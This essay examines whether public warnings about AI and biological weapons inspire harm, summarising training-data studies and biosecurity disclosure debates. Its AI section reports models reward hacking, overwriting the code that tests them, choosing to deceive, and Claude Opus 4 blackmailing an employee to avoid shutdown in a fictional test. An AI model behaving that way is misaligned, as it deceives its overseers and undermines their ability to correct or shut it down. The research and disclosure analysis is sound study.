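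Saying less about harm would also give people less reason to act. A legislator who hears only that philosophers have yet to agree on what a machine should value has no obvious reason to delay a profitable product, and a young researcher has no reason to risk a career on safety. The size of the possible harm makes the subject urgent. The founders' emails suggest that the claim that nobody can stop the technology deserves more care than descriptions of the harm. Altman began with that claim in 2015, and without it he would have had no case for building AI before Google did. People who warn about AI can describe how bad the outcome might be without telling their audience that somebody is bound to build it.

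## AI models trained on text about misbehaving AI

Warnings about AI also reach AI systems, because companies train language models on huge collections of text that include research papers, news reports and novels about machines turning on people. Some researchers suspect that this text makes models more likely to behave in the ways it describes, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them.

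A company trains a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection, and so picks up facts, styles and patterns in how characters behave. In post-training, the company turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on good answers and rewarding desired responses. If most AI characters in the pretraining text lie or resist shutdown, a model playing an AI assistant may do the same, even if it has no desires.

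Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained a model on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". They then told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, and it replied in German.

*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) proposed experiments to test whether the same thing happens with bad behaviour. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), a researcher at Google DeepMind, later told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Much of the misbehaviour that researchers have found in AI systems closely matches what people had already described online. Turner pointed out that this could be because those writers predicted well, or because researchers find only what they look for.

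Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because transcripts of those experiments had got into the training data. But the transcripts showed the deception itself, so they were closer to demonstrations than to warnings.

### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone could change a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve, as when a program rigs the test that grades it. The researchers used a Claude model to write two collections of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the other a world in which it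 never does. Neither collection included an example of Claude reward hacking.

They continued the pretraining of several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that made cheating tempting. For example, a model had to write a highly persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as reward hacking. The table gives the reward-hacking rates for the two most capable models.

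| Model | No added documents | "Claude cheats" documents | "Claude never cheats" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Reward hacking roughly doubled in both models after training on the first collection and fell somewhat after the second. But the second-largest model in the series did not cheat more after training on text saying that Claude cheats, and the researchers could not explain why.

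More blatant cheating was rare. After post-training that taught it only how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on the "Claude cheats" documents tried in 0.09% of cases to overwrite the code that tested its work, compared with 0.02% for the model without added documents.

More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to about zero, and an increase in deceptive behaviour disappeared under all but one method, which left a slight increase. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking persisted, though some may have been noise. In a further experiment, all the models showed little sign of reasoning about how to maximise reward after post-training. When the researchers then rewarded cheating, this reasoning returned much more often in models that had earlier trained on the "Claude cheats" documents. The documents had apparently affected how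 the models responded to later training, even after their effect was no longer visible.

The experiment exposed the model to a stronger message than ordinary warnings do. The "Claude cheats" collection contained about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), all in a block at the end of pretraining, whereas ordinary warnings are scattered through a vastly larger collection. The documents also stated as fact that Claude always cheats, while most warnings are about what some future AI might do. In that respect, they were more like the Petrified Forest sign about past thieves than like a safety paper.

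### Training with and without the text

Hu and colleagues took models already trained on ordinary text and trained them on additional documents, so they could not tell how much the ordinary text had contributed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models whose pretraining data differed only in its material about AI. The models were small by commercial standards, at 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

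One model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and unfavourable descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

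The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left scenarios like those in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect spread to them.

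| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about misbehaving AI had a surprisingly small effect. It raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in the scenarios the documents covered, and did not raise it in other scenarios. Random guessing would produce 50%, so even the higher rate may reflect a model with no consistent preference. The ordinary training text may already have contained so much about misbehaving AI that adding more made little difference.

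Filtering had a larger effect, which supports the hypothesis better because it concerns text that people really wrote. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI. The result therefore shows that something in ordinary writing about AI led these models to make worse choices, but not that warnings or stories about evil machines were responsible.

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, including in scenarios they did not cover. Many of them described an AI that considered a harmful action and explained why it chose otherwise. The filtered training text contained very little about either the temptation to cause harm or the reasons not to.

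All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. That 25-point gap was down from 36 points before post-training. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Some of the harm survived in other versions, where they added the bad examples only late in training.

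Further training may also undo some of the benefits of post-training. According to a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the discussion site LessWrong, further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices.

Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each version only once, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Their post-training was also simpler than a large company's. Its safety examples mostly concerned users misusing the model, while the test was about deception and seeking power. A company that trained directly against those behaviours might close more of the gap.

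### What the companies found

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same artificial documents on a far more capable model, about the size of its commercial o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might hide differences between them.

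On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences were smaller than in the original study and tended to shrink with post-training. They mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untouched copy, and on one measure the documents about bad AI helped more than those about good AI. On tasks such as coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, the three models had similar average scores. OpenAI suggested that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of misbehaviour more prominent. If so, text about bad AI can sometimes work as a warning to the model.

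Anthropic viewed the hypothesis more favourably two months later. In a fictional test, its models read company emails showing that an employee was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", in a post quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

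*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful, technical account. It concludes that post-training had consisted almost entirely of chat and had barely covered situations in which a model acts by itself, so the model relied on patterns from pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since post-training had shaped the Claude character in particular.

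They then trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents about those principles kept their advantage through a further round of training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

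*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objected that this research had little to do with the company's public claim. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about.) The objection is largely right. The experiments show that good stories can reduce blackmail, but not that stories about evil AI caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have had to train a model without those stories and see whether it still blackmailed anyone. The scenario reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model could have learned from stories about humans that a character who can exploit a secret will do so.

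Anthropic also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. These scores can't be credited to better stories alone, because the company changed its training in several ways at once. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios structured like the test.

Differences in training could partly explain why the two companies' results appear to conflict. OpenAI used short scenarios about AI in general, then trained its model in reasoning unrelated to safety. Anthropic used documents about its own model's character, and its later training encouraged the same character. Text about AI seems to have a more lasting effect when post-training reinforces it.

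A September 2026 study gives another reason not to rely on documents alone. Models that learn to cheat during training, which is called reward hacking, can start to misbehave in many other ways, but developers can prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection in advance by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to cheat.

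### Filters, labels and better stories

Developers could remove text about misbehaving AI before pretraining. The main objection is that this would also remove knowledge that safety work needs. A model that has never read about deceptive AI may be worse at recognising deception and less useful to researchers trying to prevent it. Filtering may also be unnecessary, because Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of well-behaved AI worked about as well without filtering as with it.

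Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that developers should remove from training data discussions of the security measures they use against their own models. A misaligned model would then have to work out for itself how to evade those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. This narrower filter is easier to defend because such discussions are a direct information hazard. They could help a model misbehave successfully whether or not they made it more inclined to try.

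Another proposal is to keep the stories, label them as good or bad, and train the model not to draw on the bad ones. Transformer explains that a filter must catch roughly 90% of the problematic text to work, whereas a model might learn from labelled examples to recognise similar unlabelled stories.

Adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data has the best evidence so far and takes fairly little training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining, though average scores on general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The stories may not even have to be about AI. *Special Persona Training* describes an experiment that trained a model on half a billion tokens of stories about benevolent angelic creatures, then told the model it was one of these creatures, with "mildly positive" results.

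Writers could also say less. *Consider keeping your threat models private* suggests this on the basis of the study by Hu and colleagues, but only for threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. It would achieve little for more familiar fears, since stories about them are already widespread. A comment under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* adds that self-censorship would have a negligible effect among the trillions of other training tokens. Developers have more influence because they can change the whole mixture of training data.

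### A disposition without a cause to serve

In these experiments, researchers can train the same model with and without a set of documents and compare the results, a comparison that the history of al-Qaeda or Ishii doesn't allow. They found that descriptions containing no instructions can change how often a model behaves badly, which in brb243's formula is a change in the probability of use. The results also loosely fit the definition of spirit hazard, because the documents changed what the models treated as normal behaviour for an AI.

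A model extends patterns in its training text, and a developer can weaken one pattern by adding examples of another. Al-Zawahiri was taking up a cause when he argued for a weapons project, and nobody could have ended al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax by giving its members more uplifting things to read. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how human readers respond to warnings. Even for AI, the experiments provide much stronger evidence that large amounts of targeted text can change a model than that ordinary public warnings have made any finished product more dangerous.

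## How openly to speak about a risk

Someone who discovers a serious danger can tell almost nobody, tell everyone, or describe it publicly in a way that makes it less attractive to attackers. Specialists in biosecurity, the effort to stop people misusing biology, disagree about which is best. In *Anonymous answers*, a series of interviews by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 11 officials, grantmakers and researchers, identified by number, explain how they handle the problem. The interviewers chose people they trusted, so the replies are useful for their reasons but don't show how common each view is.

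### Telling only people who can act

Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards and points out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert is careful about discussing even broad categories of threat, and speaks publicly only when there is no other way to reach the right audience. Expert 11 thinks biosecurity should recruit more experts but should never become a popular movement.

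Before telling anyone about a risk, Expert 10 asks whether the information is necessary to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to take that action, and whether the listener can be discreet. If any answer is no, Expert 10 thinks hard about whether to speak and often consults colleagues first.

brb243, whose post introduced the term "spirit hazard", also wanted people to share risky topics only with the relevant decision-makers. In a later comment, brb243 said that people should share risky information if it meets four conditions:

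- Using the information to do harm would be costly.
- The group that hears it is very unlikely to use it to make riskier behaviour normal.
- Keeping it from the group would probably lead decision-makers to increase the risk.
- One person could not do the harm alone, because others would prevent it.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could argue that they met all four conditions. But the conditions are too strict for some ordinary cases. A flaw in banking software that one person could exploit with few resources fails the first condition, yet somebody has to tell the bank. The second condition is also hard to apply, because the speaker must know how the audience will react.

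### The costs of secrecy

A commenter on brb243's post gave two reasons to tell more people about a risk. Outsiders can hold an AI company to account for unsafe practices only if they know which practices are unsafe and why. Spreading information also lets more people look for a solution, as when computer security researchers publish flaws so that others can fix them. The commenter accepted that this reasoning does not justify explosives experts posting bomb recipes.

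brb243 agreed about accountability but replied that a crowd helps only when the solution is still missing and the crowd has the skills to find it. If the remaining task is to sign a treaty or pay for laboratory safety, a few officials can do it. This is true, but officials may not do it until journalists or voters press them.

Several experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews wanted more openness. When Expert 3 started in biosecurity, colleagues were so reluctant to describe the problem that it was hard even to define. Expert 3 thinks secrecy leads people to overestimate or underestimate risks, and that a few people from similar backgrounds are unlikely to find the best solutions. Expert 9 favours publicity when a weakness needs political action and money, because governments can't fix a problem they haven't heard about. But Expert 9 also wants a measured tone, and distinguishes between briefing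 policymakers and immediately writing a newspaper article.

Expert 7 complained that a few people in the field had gained a great deal of influence by citing information hazards, and that where Expert 7 could check their reasoning, they made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust. Bostrom quotes a similar argument by Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from it and so have a personal reason to see publication as dangerous. Outsiders therefore have reason to be sceptical when someone who benefits from a secret says that revealing it would be dangerous, though the warning may still be correct.

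Secrecy also makes it harder to argue for expensive precautions. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post about effective altruism's biosecurity work, gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators. Buying enough for 1% of the world's population at $500 each would cost about $40 billion, and they last around five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. A government would want to know why cheaper masks were not enough, and a full answer might involve describing the attack its advisers fear.

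A commenter replied that advocates should use the least hazardous justification available. Natural outbreaks are a good enough reason to stockpile basic masks, and the risk of a laboratory accident could justify better equipment. This avoids publicising the risk of an attack, but it may conceal the advocates' main reason. A mentor quoted in the post says that advocacy of this kind has already made others suspicious.

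People keep quiet about risks for reasons other than fear of misuse, and calling all silence protection against information hazards makes it look more necessary than it is. Another commenter, who ran a biosecurity grant programme, said that the programme could share much more of its work, and that the obstacles included donor relationships, public relations and lack of time. Expert 8 said that governments often avoid accusing other countries of having biological weapons because they want to work with them later.

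### Describing the tedious reality

Expert 5 thinks that people should talk openly about biological weapons but describe how hard an attack would be. A story in which someone builds a weapon in a garage in two months and kills a billion people sounds wonderful to anyone who wants to do that. Expert 5 says such a project would actually take years, cost a great deal, meet constant obstacles and probably end in arrest. Telling people this should discourage a lone attacker, while the garage story may motivate one to try, even if the attempt later fails.

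This advice fits al-Zawahiri's message to Atef, which repeated a claim that biological weapons were simple to make. Following it would also have improved much of the coverage of the toxic molecules that MegaSyn generated. But nobody has tested whether accounts of failure and expense discourage potential attackers. The closest evidence comes from suicide reporting, where deaths fell after guidelines on wording were introduced, but the audience there is very different.

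The tedious version also makes it harder to raise money for defence. A minister who hears that an attack would probably fail has less reason to pay for protection against one, so officials and researchers have an incentive to tell the exciting version. Honest descriptions of the difficulties will also reassure people less if technology removes some of those difficulties. Listing the difficulties may help a capable reader plan how to overcome them, so it is safer to say that the work is long and unreliable than to explain exactly where it fails.

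### Whether attackers lack ideas or skills

Expert 11 fears giving attackers an idea, but Expert 9 doubts that a lack of ideas is what holds them back. Expert 9 argues that anyone able to exploit a new biological technique can already read and understand the scientific literature, and that someone without that ability might learn something new from a warning but would struggle to use it. Expert 9 reached this view partly through the debate over horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists had made from synthetic DNA. Publicity seemed worthwhile because the danger was getting too little attention and governments had policies available to reduce it.

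Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had criticised the MegaSyn paper as alarmist, argues more broadly that threat assessments underrate tacit knowledge and the difficulty of combining the many stages of weapons development, according to Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026). Her argument supports Expert 9. If she is right, a general warning gives most attackers little practical help.

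But an attacker can get the idea first and look for the skills later. Al-Zawahiri proposed hiring a specialist, and al-Qaeda hired one. The group apparently still failed, which supports Expert 9's view of the likely outcome but not their view of whether warnings can start an attempt.

A potential attacker may also have the idea and the skills but lack permission. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of software that imitates people's voices. A scammer who sees its potential may still have to convince a boss that it works well enough to justify the cost, and a claim by a respected outside authority would help. Al-Zawahiri was in much the same position when he wrote to Atef. A warning can therefore be dangerous even if its most capable readers learn nothing new from it, because they can show it to the person who controls the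 money.

### Whether defenders need a public

Voice imitation also shows how precautions against different hazards can conflict. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that researchers can limit attention hazards by being careful about describing misuse to journalists. But public concern may persuade technology companies to build tools that detect imitated voices, or telephone companies to make it harder for callers to fake their numbers. If researchers keep quiet, scammers may take longer to notice the software, but when they do, their victims will be undefended.

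How much publicity defenders need depends on who has to act. Expert 5 complains that the American government doesn't tell companies that make DNA to order about all the sequences it considers dangerous. Those companies could refuse more of the dangerous orders if they knew what to look for, and the government could tell them privately. Even Expert 11 might accept this. A fault in a widely used product may need wider publicity, because millions of people may have to change what they do.

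In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian add that the comparison with computer security can mislead. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw, but a biological weakness may be very hard to fix. Better indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt would help against many diseases, so people can work on them without knowing about a specific new weapon. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend using well-known historical examples in discussions, and they include the MegaSyn experiment in their list of topics that seem safe.

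Telling only trusted people about a risk relies on vetting, which can fail. Bakerlee and Alexanian mention Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. He had passed the checks for working with dangerous material, so a rule limiting knowledge to approved specialists would not have excluded him.

### How long silence lasts

Expert 3 argues that secrecy often fails because people keep rediscovering the same ideas. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that rediscovery can take a long time. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, although the idea looked obvious once someone had explained it. Even temporary silence may be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

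They illustrate this with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If everyone keeps quiet, people will rediscover it in 10 years, and the world will be exposed for the remaining 20. If someone reveals it today, the world will be exposed for all 30 years, which is 50% longer.

Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe. That is correct only if the design alone has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. If it accounts for 5% of the total risk, as they first say, early disclosure raises that total by one fortieth, for example from 10% to 10.25%. Their example also leaves out any benefit from an earlier warning. If 10 more years of preparation cut the yearly danger from the design by a third, the total danger over the 30 years would be no greater than over the 20.

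Silence also works less well when people notice it, because, as Bostrom warned, trying to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable. In a comment under *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, one of the two people who wrote the guidance acknowledged that cautious colleagues might consider the guidance itself an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that there are dangerous ideas to find.

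The remedy is to be discreet about the secrecy as well. An author can leave a detail out of a first draft without announcing the omission, and someone in a meeting can change the subject without calling the previous one dangerous. Neither is possible once a paper has caused a public argument. But outsiders who don't know a detail is missing can't ask whether the author was right to leave it out.

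### When anyone can disclose

Keeping a risk secret usually requires everyone who knows about it to stay silent. Suppose several people independently discover the same danger, all want to do what is best for the world, and each decides whether to publish. Even if most of them think publication would do more harm than good, one who disagrees can make the information public. The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

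In their model, publishing has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person estimates that value with some random error. If each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking publishing is good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, publishing does one unit of net harm and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, so each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publishing is good.

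| People who know | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 25 | 99% |

The group in this model publishes too often, even though nobody in it is careless, selfish or biased towards publishing. Cautious people can hold back, but they can't stop others from publishing. People's errors are independent in the model, which may overstate the problem. Colleagues who trained together often make the same mistake, so adding more of them changes the outcome less.

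Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He at first vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in other physicists. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British atomic bomb project. But Leo Szilard had the same idea and was already warning the Americans, so Rotblat's silence would probably not have delayed things for long. News organisations more routinely face the problem that staying silent achieves little if others speak. If 20 of them know of a celebrity's suicide and 19 withhold the details, the public will still learn them from the twentieth.

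Talking to the others can help, since one of them may know a reason against publishing that the optimist has missed. But the people involved may not know who the others are, and telling them may spread the secret. Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the problem by considering what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If everyone else with similar evidence decided against publishing, the lone supporter has probably overestimated the benefits.

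Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious people should be when others could also publish. In their example, good and bad disclosures are equally likely, and the typical error in estimating a disclosure's value is as large as the typical benefit or harm. If only one person can publish, they should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. If two people can, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 units, and if four can, at least one unit.

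The same reasoning applies in reverse when anyone can prevent publication. If every author, funder and reviewer must consent to a warning, the person most pessimistic about its effects decides, and the group will suppress some warnings it should have issued. Individual vetoes therefore replace a bias towards publishing with a bias towards silence. A majority vote would avoid both biases, provided that the losing side respected the result.

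### Advice for researchers and funders

Lewis and colleagues recommend that before researchers begin, they try to predict which work will produce hazardous information. They also recommend considering how much the information would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones, and disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad actors.

A 2011 dispute over bird flu shows what happens when people consider these questions late. Two research groups had produced versions of H5N1 that could spread between mammals, and an American advisory board only recommended against publishing their papers once the journals had received them. Critics feared the results would help someone create a dangerous strain, while supporters said they would help scientists recognise one emerging in nature. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors" here. Secrecy hinders people who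 would misuse the work, but it also makes the natural virus harder to monitor.

Deciding how openly to speak about a risk is easier if there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who gets access to the information, or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Ovadya and Whittlestone separate the questions of what to release, when and to whom. For example, researchers might publish a paper now, give the software only to approved users, and release it more widely once defences exist.

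In October 2025 the research organisation RAND turned similar ideas into a procedure for one of its own centres. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes 26 questions for researchers to answer early in a project and again before publication. Depending on the risk, the centre then publishes everything, removes methods or data, shares the results only with selected people, or abandons the research. The paper also includes an adviser's warning that information is very hard to control after it has been given to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

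Atanda and colleagues rely on a doubtful version of the al-Qaeda story. They write that al-Zawahiri started the anthrax programme in 2001 and that the group began growing anthrax using published methods. But al-Zawahiri's message dates from 1999, and Leitenberg concluded that al-Qaeda never had a disease-causing strain. Atanda and colleagues' account makes detailed methods look like the main danger, which may be why the second option is to remove methods and data. Removing them reduces the harm a reader can do, but not the interest a warning arouses.

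*Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), published for funders by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the advice to think ahead into practice. It recommends that grant holders have one plan for handling sensitive findings before publication and another for pausing work and notifying the funder if they discover something unexpectedly dangerous. But the guidance is designed for laboratory work on infectious agents and toxins, and it doesn't yet cover research done entirely on computers. It would not have applied to the MegaSyn experiment or to William Cohen's broadcast with the bag of sugar.

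### A break-even calculation

Publicity is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes by inspiring people:

expected harm prevented > audience size × share moved to attempt × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a scientist is considering a public warning about a biological weapon that would kill 10,000 people. The numbers here are invented. Without the warning, there is a 5% chance that an existing group uses the weapon. The warning would lead to defences that cut this chance to 3.5%, preventing 150 expected deaths (1.5% of 10,000).

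Ten million people would hear the warning, and one in ten million would be moved to attempt an attack. Each attempt would have a 1% chance of success, even against the new defences. The expected harm is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths. On these numbers the scientist should speak, because the warning would prevent 50 more deaths than it would cause.

Some of these numbers affect the answer less than they seem to. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the harm and the benefit of speaking both rise tenfold, so the scientist should still speak. A mistake about how hard the weapon is to make also partly cancels out, because the difficulty affects existing groups as well as new ones. Broadcasters and newspapers can estimate the size of the audience fairly well, but nobody can reliably estimate the share of people who would be moved to attempt an attack,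 and that share affects only the harm.

| Share moved to attempt | Expected attempts | Expected deaths caused | Effect after subtracting 150 deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10 | 140 fewer deaths |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100 | 50 fewer deaths |
| 1 in 5 million | 2 | 200 | 50 more deaths |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1,000 | 850 more deaths |

The warning breaks even if it inspires 1.5 attempts, so the decision depends on whether it would inspire one or two people out of ten million. No survey could measure this. People planning mass murder are unlikely to admit it, and a sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly include none of them. The five-point scales that institutions use to rate likelihood are too coarse to help. Atanda and colleagues warn that such a scale can put chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same category, even though the expected harm differs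 a hundredfold.

We can also learn less from earlier warnings than we might hope. Suppose warnings like this one inspire an average of two attempts each, enough to make them harmful. Any one of them would still have a 14% chance of inspiring none. Even an actual attempt might stay secret, as al-Qaeda's could have if a journalist had not bought two computers in Kabul.

The benefit of publicity is also uncertain, but people can investigate it before they speak. They can ask which officials would act, what defence those officials would pay for, and whether a private briefing would be enough to persuade them. If there is no good defence, or the government would build the same one anyway, publicity prevents little harm, and inspiring even a tiny share of listeners to cause the harm would outweigh the benefit.

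Telling fewer people can be more dangerous, because some audiences are more likely to try to cause the harm, or to succeed if they try. Suppose the scientist instead briefs ten governments in private. If each has a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme as a result, and each programme has a 20% chance of leading to an attack, the chance of an attack is about 2%. That is twice the 1% chance from telling ten million members of the public.
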